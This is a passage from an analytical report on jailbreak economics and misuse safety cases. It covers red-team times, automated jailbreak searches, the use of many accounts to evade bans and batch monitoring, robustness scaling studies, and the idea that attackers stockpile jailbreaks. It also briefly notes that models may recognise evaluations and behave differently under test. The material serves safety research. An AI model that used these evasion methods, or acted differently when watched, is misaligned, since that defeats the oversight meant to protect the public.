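The production version adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run a model, assuming the last generation added 23.7%, as the original did. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, which is 5,000 a day for a service that handles ten million.

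The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. They would have produced 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with about a 32% chance of none. The tests also used different questions, prizes and guarded models. The results suggest that Anthropic cut the computation without making the system easier to break, but they don't show that the system became much harder to break.

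Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. By the rule of three, testers like these would need at least 580 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. Other attackers may be much faster. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

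### How long do experts take?

The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards with its own specialists. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known technique. Breaking the later system's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

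For an expert paid $100 an hour, that raises the cost of an attack from about $17 to $700. A fortyfold rise is real progress, but $700 would not stop a determined group that could hire such an expert. The shortage of people with the skill is probably a bigger obstacle than their wages.

Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team says jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for less protected kinds of harm. Across providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

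In 2026, the institute still took hours or days to break safeguards against cyber misuse. Its red team broke those on GPT-5.5 in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor for an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which would cost over $700,000 at a dollar an hour. According to the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's account, the institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some of them within hours. OpenAI's search may have removed many others.

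Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model includes interim results from the institute, whose red team found a jailbreak within a few hours for single questions on topics such as finding vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute warned that it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of test, so these times should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

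Less specialised attackers did worse. SC Media reports that participants in a public bug bounty put in about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work, but found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. They attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell almost fivefold, though OpenAI chose the test set. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. Anthropic's severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

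### Defending the account as well as the message

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks automatically, for $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. These prices leave out the months its researchers spent developing the technique. The searches set off the classifiers many times, and the companies had exempted the institute's accounts from bans.

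If developing the tool took 500 hours at $100 an hour, it cost $50,000, about 150 times as much as the search against Anthropic's classifiers. Someone who obtained the finished tool would pay only about $330 for a new jailbreak, and someone who obtained the jailbreak would pay only for the messages. The $330 is therefore a marginal cost for an attacker who wants many jailbreaks, but a fixed cost for one who wants many answers from the same jailbreak.

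At $330 for 660,000 queries, each query costs a twentieth of a cent, so usage fees hardly deter anyone. But the number of queries makes the attack visible. If half of them triggered a flag and the company closed each account after its hundredth flag, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. At $10 each, these would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. A classifier that fails to stop an attack on a single message can therefore still make the attack expensive, if someone acts on the flags.

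Innocent customers rarely collect so many flags. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 messages a month triggers one flag every two months on average. Chemists and security researchers trigger more, so a strict limit would lock out some of the people with the best reasons to ask. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they inconvenience harmless users.

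Developers have found ways to reduce this burden. When Fable 5's cyber classifiers flag a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers it. Anthropic also gives a small number of vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without those restrictions. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk and has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk.

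An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over many accounts so that no single account stands out. *Batch monitoring*, which examines many conversations together, can help detect this because an automated search tends to produce many similar messages. But it has to detect the attack during the search, because a finished jailbreak may need only one message per question and set off no alarm.

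Bans also make long projects harder to complete. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the attacker's cost grows exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak. The growth is exponential only if a failure sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose a project has 20 steps and each attempt at a step works half the time. An attacker who can retry a failed step needs 40 attempts on average. If every failure ends the project, for example because the attacker is banned, about one project in a million succeeds.

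Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacking program that had up to 400 turns and could go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. The program succeeded 5.4% of the time, mostly on simple tasks, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. In a separate benchmark on building software exploits, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, which gives an attacker time to make some progress first.

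### Patching

A patch reduces the number of times an attacker can use a jailbreak. If an expert spends $700 worth of labour finding one and uses it 1,000 times, each use costs 70 cents. If the company fixes the vulnerability after ten uses, each use costs $70.

The company first has to learn about the jailbreak, and criminals have no reason to report theirs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

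A fix may also cover little more than the reported attack. OpenAI blocked the specific jailbreaks the institute had found in GPT-5.6, but the institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

Patching can be very expensive for the defender too. CybersecAsia reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 shortly after its launch. The US Commerce Department then imposed export controls, which led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic restored it with a new classifier, which the company says blocks that jailbreak over 99% of the time. If 1% of attempts still worked, an attacker would need about a hundred on average, and the failed attempts would give Anthropic grounds to investigate the account.

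Bans and patches work only while the developer runs the model. An attacker with a downloaded copy can switch off the filters and remove the trained refusals at little cost, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Even when models are hosted, a strong defence on one protects the public only from attackers who can't use a less well defended one. Google DeepMind has had a formal safety framework since May 2024, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the cheaper models to break in the comparison by Timm and colleagues.

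## Does the gap close as models and computing budgets grow?

The costs described so far come from particular models and particular attack and defence budgets, all of which can grow. A developer can build a larger model, do more adversarial training (training the model on attacks found against it) or let the model reason for longer before it answers. An attacker can search for longer or use a more capable model to write the attacks. Researchers have mostly measured these changes separately, and the results are mixed.

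### Larger models and more adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) was the first large public study of how robustness changes when attackers and defenders both use more computing power. It covered ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Six of the seven tasks were classification tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. An attack on these tasks succeeded if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was harmful. The seventh task, used only with Qwen2.5, was StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that call for a written answer.

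Howe and colleagues used three attacks that each add a short string to the end of the input. Besides GCG, they used RandomToken, which tries random strings, and BEAST, which builds a string token by token from the most promising candidates.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, they worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks on StrongREJECT better, but Howe and colleagues think this is because those versions had already had safety training.

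Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues ran an attack on 200 training examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation overall, because each round took more.

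Howe and colleagues then plotted the defender's total compute for adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs per input for GCG to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and a straight line with slope s means that

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s

With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles the training compute forces the attacker to double their compute as well. The slope was below 1 at every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, 100 times as much defence compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

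But larger models also moved the line up and to the left, in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues write that if this continues, large enough models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. Part of such a shift is automatic when compute is counted in FLOPs, because each attack step takes more compute on a larger model. This accounted for most of the rise in compute that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured for GCG. The shift for Pythia seems to go beyond this effect, since larger Pythia models also took more attack steps to break and fewer rounds of training to protect. Different sizes of Qwen2.5 took similar numbers of attack steps.

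A slope below 1 is also less one-sided than it looks, because the developer runs adversarial training once, while the attacker in this study runs a new search for every input. At a 2% success rate, the attacker needs about 50 searches per success. An attacker with a reusable jailbreak would not need a new search each time, but the study did not test reusable strings.

### How far does the trend extend?

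*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the Pythia runs, using eight model sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters. The defence compute needed to reduce GCG's success rate on the spam task to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78). Because all the Pythia models were originally trained on the same amount of text, their original training compute grows in proportion to N. Defence compute therefore fell from about 0.3% of original training compute to 0.03% as model size increased.

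By this estimate, a model 100 times as large needs about 16 times as much defence compute, while the attack it has to withstand, 128 steps of GCG, takes about 100 times as much. On this measure, larger models favour the defender, although Canale estimates only the defender's compute. The smallest models were trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which probably exaggerates how much compute the small ones need. Among the four smallest sizes, which were trained for the same number of rounds, the exponent could be anything from −0.37 to 0.87.

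More seriously, these curves show the compute needed for only one kind of attack. Howe and colleagues trained models against GCG strings at the end of the input, then tested them with the string in other positions. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the string was 90% of the way through the text, but no model size reliably resisted it at the beginning. An attacker who knows this doesn't need the compute the curves show, because moving the string takes far less than a longer search.

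Training on a weak attack also generalised badly. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained against RandomToken, whatever its size, reached the 10% target against GCG, and the best result was 15%. Training against GCG did protect models against BEAST, a weaker attack.

Howe and colleagues tested only adversarial training, and suggest that generating training attacks with less compute, or combining several defences, could improve the slope. That is possible, but the trend measured on these classifiers would still have to hold for far larger models that write free text. Even the simpler relation between attack success and the number of attempts is hard to extrapolate. *Escaping Alignment* reports that leaving out the prompts on which about 10,000 attempts had failed makes a model look easier to attack than it is.

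Research on scaling goes back further for image classifiers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws to adversarial training, as Debenedetti and colleagues had done in 2023. According to Howe and colleagues, both groups concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem.

Scale has helped make image classifiers more robust, though. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained an image classifier with about a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. The classifier labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and 71% when a standard set of attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The 71% was over 10 points better than earlier work, but changes too small to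 notice still lowered its accuracy by 13 points. Images are also an easier case than language, because the defender can train on the same set of changes that the test allows, and language has no equivalent set.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI used o1-preview and o1-mini to test whether writing more steps makes the models harder to attack. They did not train the models on the attacks or describe the attacks to them in advance.

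In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second model that learned from up to 25 attempts, or inserted optimised numbers into the target model's internal representation of the text. In most of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning had the same effect on attacks that planted instructions in a web page.

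For requests for harmful information, by contrast, the automated attacker found a successful wording within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. It typically removed the stated bad intention, so the model's policy no longer clearly forbade an answer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law but not to make a vague one clear. They also suspect that OpenAI's policies permit some of the answers counted as successes.

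Forty human red teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried those prompts on the other four.

| Reasoning level | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

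Attackers had to do twice as much work at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The defender has to run the extra reasoning on every message, including harmless ones. If the highest level used ten times as much compute as the lowest, the slope on a plot like Howe's would be about 0.3. However, longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so many developers will use it anyway, and the added robustness then requires no further compute.

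*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, letting them reason for 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from 35%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, as OpenAI also found.

These figures assume that the attacker sees only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, longer reasoning did worse. As R1-Qwen-14B reasoned for longer, the share of cases in which its reasoning stayed free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20%. The risk grows with each token, as it does with each repeated attempt. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one such token is 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000.

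How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who plants an instruction usually needs the model to act on it, not just mention it in the reasoning, but one who wants a password or instructions for a weapon can read them in the reasoning itself. Companies such as OpenAI hide the reasoning, but Wu and colleagues cite a contest in which people extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in under 8,000 attempts. Models that call other software while they reason can also do damage before they reach an answer. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack when it used 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% when it used 8,000.

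Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though a provider can watch for unusually short reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted a harmful question and a short jailbreak into the reasoning, and the smallest model in each family resisted best. Someone running a downloaded model can easily insert text this way, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't.

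*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that process both images and text, and found that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust. If that holds more widely, extra reasoning makes adversarial training more valuable but can't replace it.

### More capable attackers

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target. The attackers were open models retrained not to refuse to take part, and the 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used PAIR and three similar methods, which imitate human tactics such as role-play and persuasion, and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The paper measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

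Better models were better attackers and also harder targets. Success depended mainly on the difference between the two, which Panfilov and colleagues define as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For the median target, the logit of the attack success rate is about 1.73 × gap − 0.79. The table applies this formula to some hypothetical pairs and to a human attacker, who Panfilov and colleagues assume would score 89.8%.

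| Attacker | Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 62% | 85% | 5% |
| Model | 80% | 85% | 20% |
| Model | 90% | 93% | 19% |
| Human | 89.8% | 85% | 49% |
| Human | 89.8% | 95% | 11% |
| Human | 89.8% | 98% | 2% |

The first two rows show how a system can become less secure without changing. When attackers replace an open model that scores 62% with one that scores 80%, their attacks on the same target succeed four times as often. In the third row both sides have improved, and the success rate is about the same as before.

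Panfilov and colleagues use the human figures to forecast that manual red teaming will lose its effectiveness once models surpass people. The forecast relies on very small differences between high exam scores, where a rise from 95% to 98% cuts predicted success to about a fifth. An exam score is also a poor measure of an expert attacker's skill. In 2026, specialists at the UK AI Security Institute still broke the cyber safeguards on leading models within hours or days, partly because they have automated tools and remember what worked. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people apply what they discover on one request to the next, which their simulated attackers did not do.

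Capability doesn't fully determine a target's resistance to attack either. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their capability scores, probably because of heavier safety training, while later Llama models followed the general trend. Developers can therefore make a model more robust than its capability alone would make it, though some of those early models also refused harmless requests.

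More capable attackers may also invent better methods, which would shift the whole curve. The agents in *Claudini* designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The formula does not account for such improvements, although Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger method succeeds across a wider capability gap.

A successful attack on a more capable model also gives the attacker more, even if it takes more attempts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. With the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as possible.

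### Do certificates scale?

Most certified classifiers with a built-in guarantee had at most 32 million parameters before Hu and colleagues trained versions of LipNeXt with 1 and 2 billion. On a 400-category part of ImageNet, widening the network from about 64 million parameters to 1 billion raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, or about 1.8 points per doubling. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 layers to 128 didn't help.

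On the full ImageNet, doubling the network from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at that radius from 21.1% to 22.4%. At 1.3 points per doubling, reaching 50% would take about 21 more doublings and a network about two million times as large. A better design could change this, as LipNeXt did, but relying on size alone would be impractical. Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the parameters without extra training images lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius tested.

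For ordinary networks, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads verification across many processors with techniques developed for training large models. This can accommodate a network that doesn't fit on one processor. It helps less with the number of cases to check, because a thousand processors are at best a thousand times faster than one, and ten more undecided neurons can multiply the number of cases by about a thousand.

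AI could reduce the labour of verification. A coding agent has already helped to write one of the best verifiers, and AI systems have written machine-checked proofs that settled open questions in complexity theory. A system that can find such proofs might also find a short proof that a particular network is robust, where a general-purpose verifier would work through the cases. But it can't find a short proof if none exists, or prove a network robust when it isn't. It would also need a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "the model never helps with a weapon".

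### Closing, constant or widening?

The best argument that the gap closes is that developers can combine a larger model, more adversarial training and longer reasoning, while an attacker with fixed skills gains nothing from any of them. This argument is most convincing where the rule is clear and the attacker controls only part of the input, as with a spam filter or an agent told to ignore instructions on a web page. Adding safeguards outside the model could make attacks even harder.

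When attacks become more expensive, verification becomes more expensive by the same factor, because a defender who relies on failed attacks has to run them. If each attempt costs ten times as much, so does each test. To show that the risk of any attack succeeding is below 1%, the defender needs about 300 tests in which the attack fails for every attempt the attacker makes, whatever the size of the model. This is the strongest argument for a constant gap. It applies to direct sampling, so a reliable way of estimating rare failures from fewer tests would weaken it.

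One argument that the gap will widen is that new abilities give attackers new routes. Models now read much longer prompts, use tools and reason at length, and a defender has to cover every combination of these. Howe and colleagues mention earlier work in which attacks that fill a long prompt with examples often worked better on larger models. Certificates cover small changes to images or a few added tokens, so the share of a model's behaviour that anyone can prove safe may shrink as the model learns to do more.

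The evidence suggests that well-defended models are becoming more costly to attack, but it doesn't show a comparable fall in the cost of verifying their defences. A better test of the trend would repeat Howe's experiment on models that write free text and record the cost of the cheapest successful attack of any kind at each model size. If that cost rose faster than the defender's spending, the defender would be gaining on attackers who are free to change their methods.

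## What can a safety case claim when robustness cannot be proved?

A developer can't claim in a safety case that nobody can jailbreak its model, because no available evidence would support that. Each of the three kinds of verification supports a narrower claim.

| Evidence | What the developer can claim | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | No input in this defined set changes the decision | Inputs outside the set, such as a reworded request |
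| Statistical bound | On prompts drawn in this way, the model fails at most this often | Attackers who choose their prompts in another way |
| Red teaming | An attacker of this kind needs at least about this much effort | More skilled attackers, and anyone who gets the method from someone else |

Text certificates cover too few inputs to rule out misuse, and a low failure rate offers little protection against people who search for failures. A safety case for misuse therefore has to rest mainly on the effort an attack takes. The developer accepts that jailbreaks exist and argues that the likely attackers won't spend enough time to find and use one.

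In 2025, Clymer and colleagues worked out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Their attacker is the novice described earlier, who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer has to show that the guarded assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold T, measured, for example, in deaths per year.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The argument takes five steps:

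1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need. If there are too many routes to harm, they can pick tasks that are unusually easy or close to harmless ones. Someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the others.
2. Red teamers try to get answers from the guarded model. They may use any wording, combine parts of several replies and start with the easiest requests. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). This gives a curve for each person, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.
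3. The developer adds time for account bans. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.
4. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. An *uplift model* converts that time into expected harm.

The uplift model assumes that people make a fixed number of attempts per year, a, and that each success causes damage D. If p(t) is the probability that an attempt of t hours succeeds, the annual risk is

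R = a × D × (average of p(t) over the times people are willing to spend)

The *uplift* is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant. To find p(t) for the guarded assistant, the developer takes the curve for the unguarded one and delays it:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per hour. A novice who would have reached some point in the project after r/Q hours now reaches it E(r) hours later.

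The result depends on how hard the red team tries, so Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for success, dropping those who do much worse than their peers, and excluding anyone with shares in the company.

It is harder to accept the assumption that a novice benefits from at most three answers a day, which is why the test allows a patch after every three successes. A real attacker who finds a universal jailbreak could ask sixty questions before the next daily patch and read the answers over the following months. Questions that depend on the results of earlier steps would still have to wait, but many others would not.

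### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 100 people start a harmful project. All of them work on it for at least 80 hours, and after that the number still working halves every 60 hours. One in ten of those who finish succeeds. The project takes 500 hours without AI and 140 hours with an unguarded model.

| Situation | Hours to finish | People who finish | Expected successes per year |
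|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 500 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Unguarded assistant | 140 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Safeguards that take 10 hours to evade | 150 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Safeguards that take 100 hours to evade | 240 | 16 | 1.6 |

Raising the evasion time from 10 to 100 hours cuts the expected number of successes by about 65%. Ten hours of evasion makes little difference because the project already takes 140 hours. At 360 hours, evading the safeguards would take an attacker as much time as the model saves.

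These results depend heavily on how persistent the attackers are. If the number still trying halved every 120 hours instead of every 60, the same increase in evasion time would cut successes by only 40%. Red teaming can measure evasion time, but no experiment can measure how long people would work towards a massacre, so that estimate comes from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that a developer who makes every assumption pessimistic may overstate the risk and end up "crying wolf".

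### One month to respond

In the example safety case, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets. If the risk is forecast to exceed T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily and checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection. Risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete their projects. This addresses the possibility that the cost of an attack suddenly falls sharply, which is plausible, for instance if a tool like the UK AI Security Institute's automated jailbreak search leaked.

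The answer works only if the harm is slow to carry out. In the invented example, an unguarded project takes 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work, so someone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could finish before the developer's month ended. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that need only a few requests as an open problem, and some cyberattacks may be among them.

The complete safety case makes three main claims:

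- The assistant can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the route that the developer studied.
- Risk stays below T as long as the developer keeps the safeguards and follows the response policy.
- The developer will in fact keep the safeguards in place and effective.

The claim about novices rests on expert judgement of the model's abilities. If the model would also substantially help trained specialists, the developer needs another argument to cover them.

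The claim that risk stays below T requires the tested system to resemble the one in use. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. A developer that relied on red-team hours from before such a change would have to repeat the tests, even if nearly all the removed blocks had stopped harmless requests.

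The model also has to behave the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues judged in 2025 that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. But Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model refuses more strictly when it recognises a test, the measured evasion time would be longer than the evasion time in use.

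Clymer and colleagues support the claim that safeguards will stay in place partly by arguing that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure inside Anthropic, whose blocking classifiers did not run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic reportedly found no misuse, but a safety case that relied on the classifiers always being on would have been wrong for those eleven months.

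### One finder, many users

The uplift model treats attempts as independent, but people can share jailbreaks. If one person in the invented example spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it, everyone else's evasion time falls to almost nothing. Expected successes then rise from 1.6 a year towards 5. If the rate reached 5 immediately and the developer needed a month to fix the vulnerability, expected successes for that month would be about 0.4 instead of 0.13.

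Someone who finds an attack method can also sell it. If they value their time at $100 an hour, they recover the cost of 100 hours by selling to 100 buyers at $100 each. A novice with almost $30,000 is clearly better off buying a method than searching for one. That budget would even cover the $14,200 that FAR.AI gave as the minimum average cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by random search.

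Clymer and colleagues anticipate much of this. Their red team has a cash budget and may buy jailbreaks, so the measured effort reflects whichever is easier, finding a jailbreak or buying one. The developer also pays bounties for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might spend. It can then patch the vulnerabilities. This works best when many people know about a jailbreak, since one of them is likely to report it. It works less well when a small group keeps a jailbreak to itself. A seller can also take the developer's money after selling to others.

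### Jailbreaks saved for later

Attackers may also have a reason not to use their best methods yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog essay, models someone who can use a jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every h months. Its value, if it works, grows by one unit each time model capability doubles, which happens every τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is therefore

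2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest when

Δ = h / ln 2 − τ

or at zero if that number is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months as the doubling time, based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. With a half-life under three months, it is best to use the jailbreak immediately.

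If attackers stockpile jailbreaks, the ones now in circulation make safeguards look stronger than they are. The essay offers no direct evidence of stockpiling, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do it. The model also leaves out reasons to use a jailbreak right away, such as needing money now.

Faster patching shortens the half-life of jailbreaks that attackers use, but one kept secret may survive until someone else discovers it. Retraining the classifiers for each new model could help more, because it might break methods that nobody has reported. Secrecy affects red teaming less than it affects records of real attacks, since testers are paid to reveal what they find now. But a jailbreak might be worth more later than the bounty, and people who expect to profit from a stronger model may not take part.

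Records of actual misuse fit several explanations. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the exception used a model from the more capable Fable or Mythos class. Strong safeguards could explain this, but attackers may also be waiting or may find weaker models good enough. Fable 5 was also on sale for only the last part of that period, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) mentions its relatively low adoption. The record also excludes any misuse that Anthropic failed to notice.

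### When attackers have another model

An attacker can also avoid a well-defended model by using an open one. Suppose people could finish the invented project in 200 hours with an open model. A quarter of the 100 people would then finish, and 2.5 would succeed each year. If the guarded model's safeguards take 100 hours to evade, the project would take 240 hours in total with that model, so attackers would do better with the open one.

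The developer of the guarded model can now truthfully claim that the model adds no risk, because it gives attackers no uplift over what is already available. But the public still faces 2.5 expected successes a year, and strengthening the guarded model further would not change that. Weakening it so that evasion took only 10 hours would raise the number to 4.5.

A safety case should report both the total risk and the developer's contribution to it. Thezvi praises Anthropic's August risk report for covering both. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't ban them from using it or patch their copies. For these models, Clymer and colleagues point to measures outside the model that make attacks less likely to succeed or limit the damage, such as using AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.

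### Effort in official guidance and company reports

Clymer and colleagues follow the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must address, describes the safeguards, tests them in two steps, and combines the evidence into an argument. The uplift model adds a way to judge whether the measured effort is enough. The institute introduced the example safety case in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, where it described this link between test results and decisions as the remaining difficulty.

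Anthropic's standard for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons also concerns the effort an attacker needs. It requires safeguards to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a model, which Anthropic interprets as putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about highly effective universal jailbreaks. The standard is similar to Clymer's argument, but it does not specify a number of hours.

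In a later risk report, Anthropic assesses the threat from publicly known universal jailbreaks, using evidence on how available they are and how the company deals with them. This accounts for the sharing of jailbreaks more directly than an average of red-team hours does. If a working jailbreak is public for two days a year, the time an expert needs to find a new one matters less than what people can do with it in those two days.

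OpenAI's argument that a serious cyberattack may need a separate jailbreak for each of many turns also rests on effort.

### A dispute over what Anthropic had claimed

A company that claims only to have made jailbreaks difficult has to expect someone to find one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because hackers could misuse it, then released Claude Fable 5, a guarded version, in June. Within days, a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US government order that led to the worldwide shutdown.

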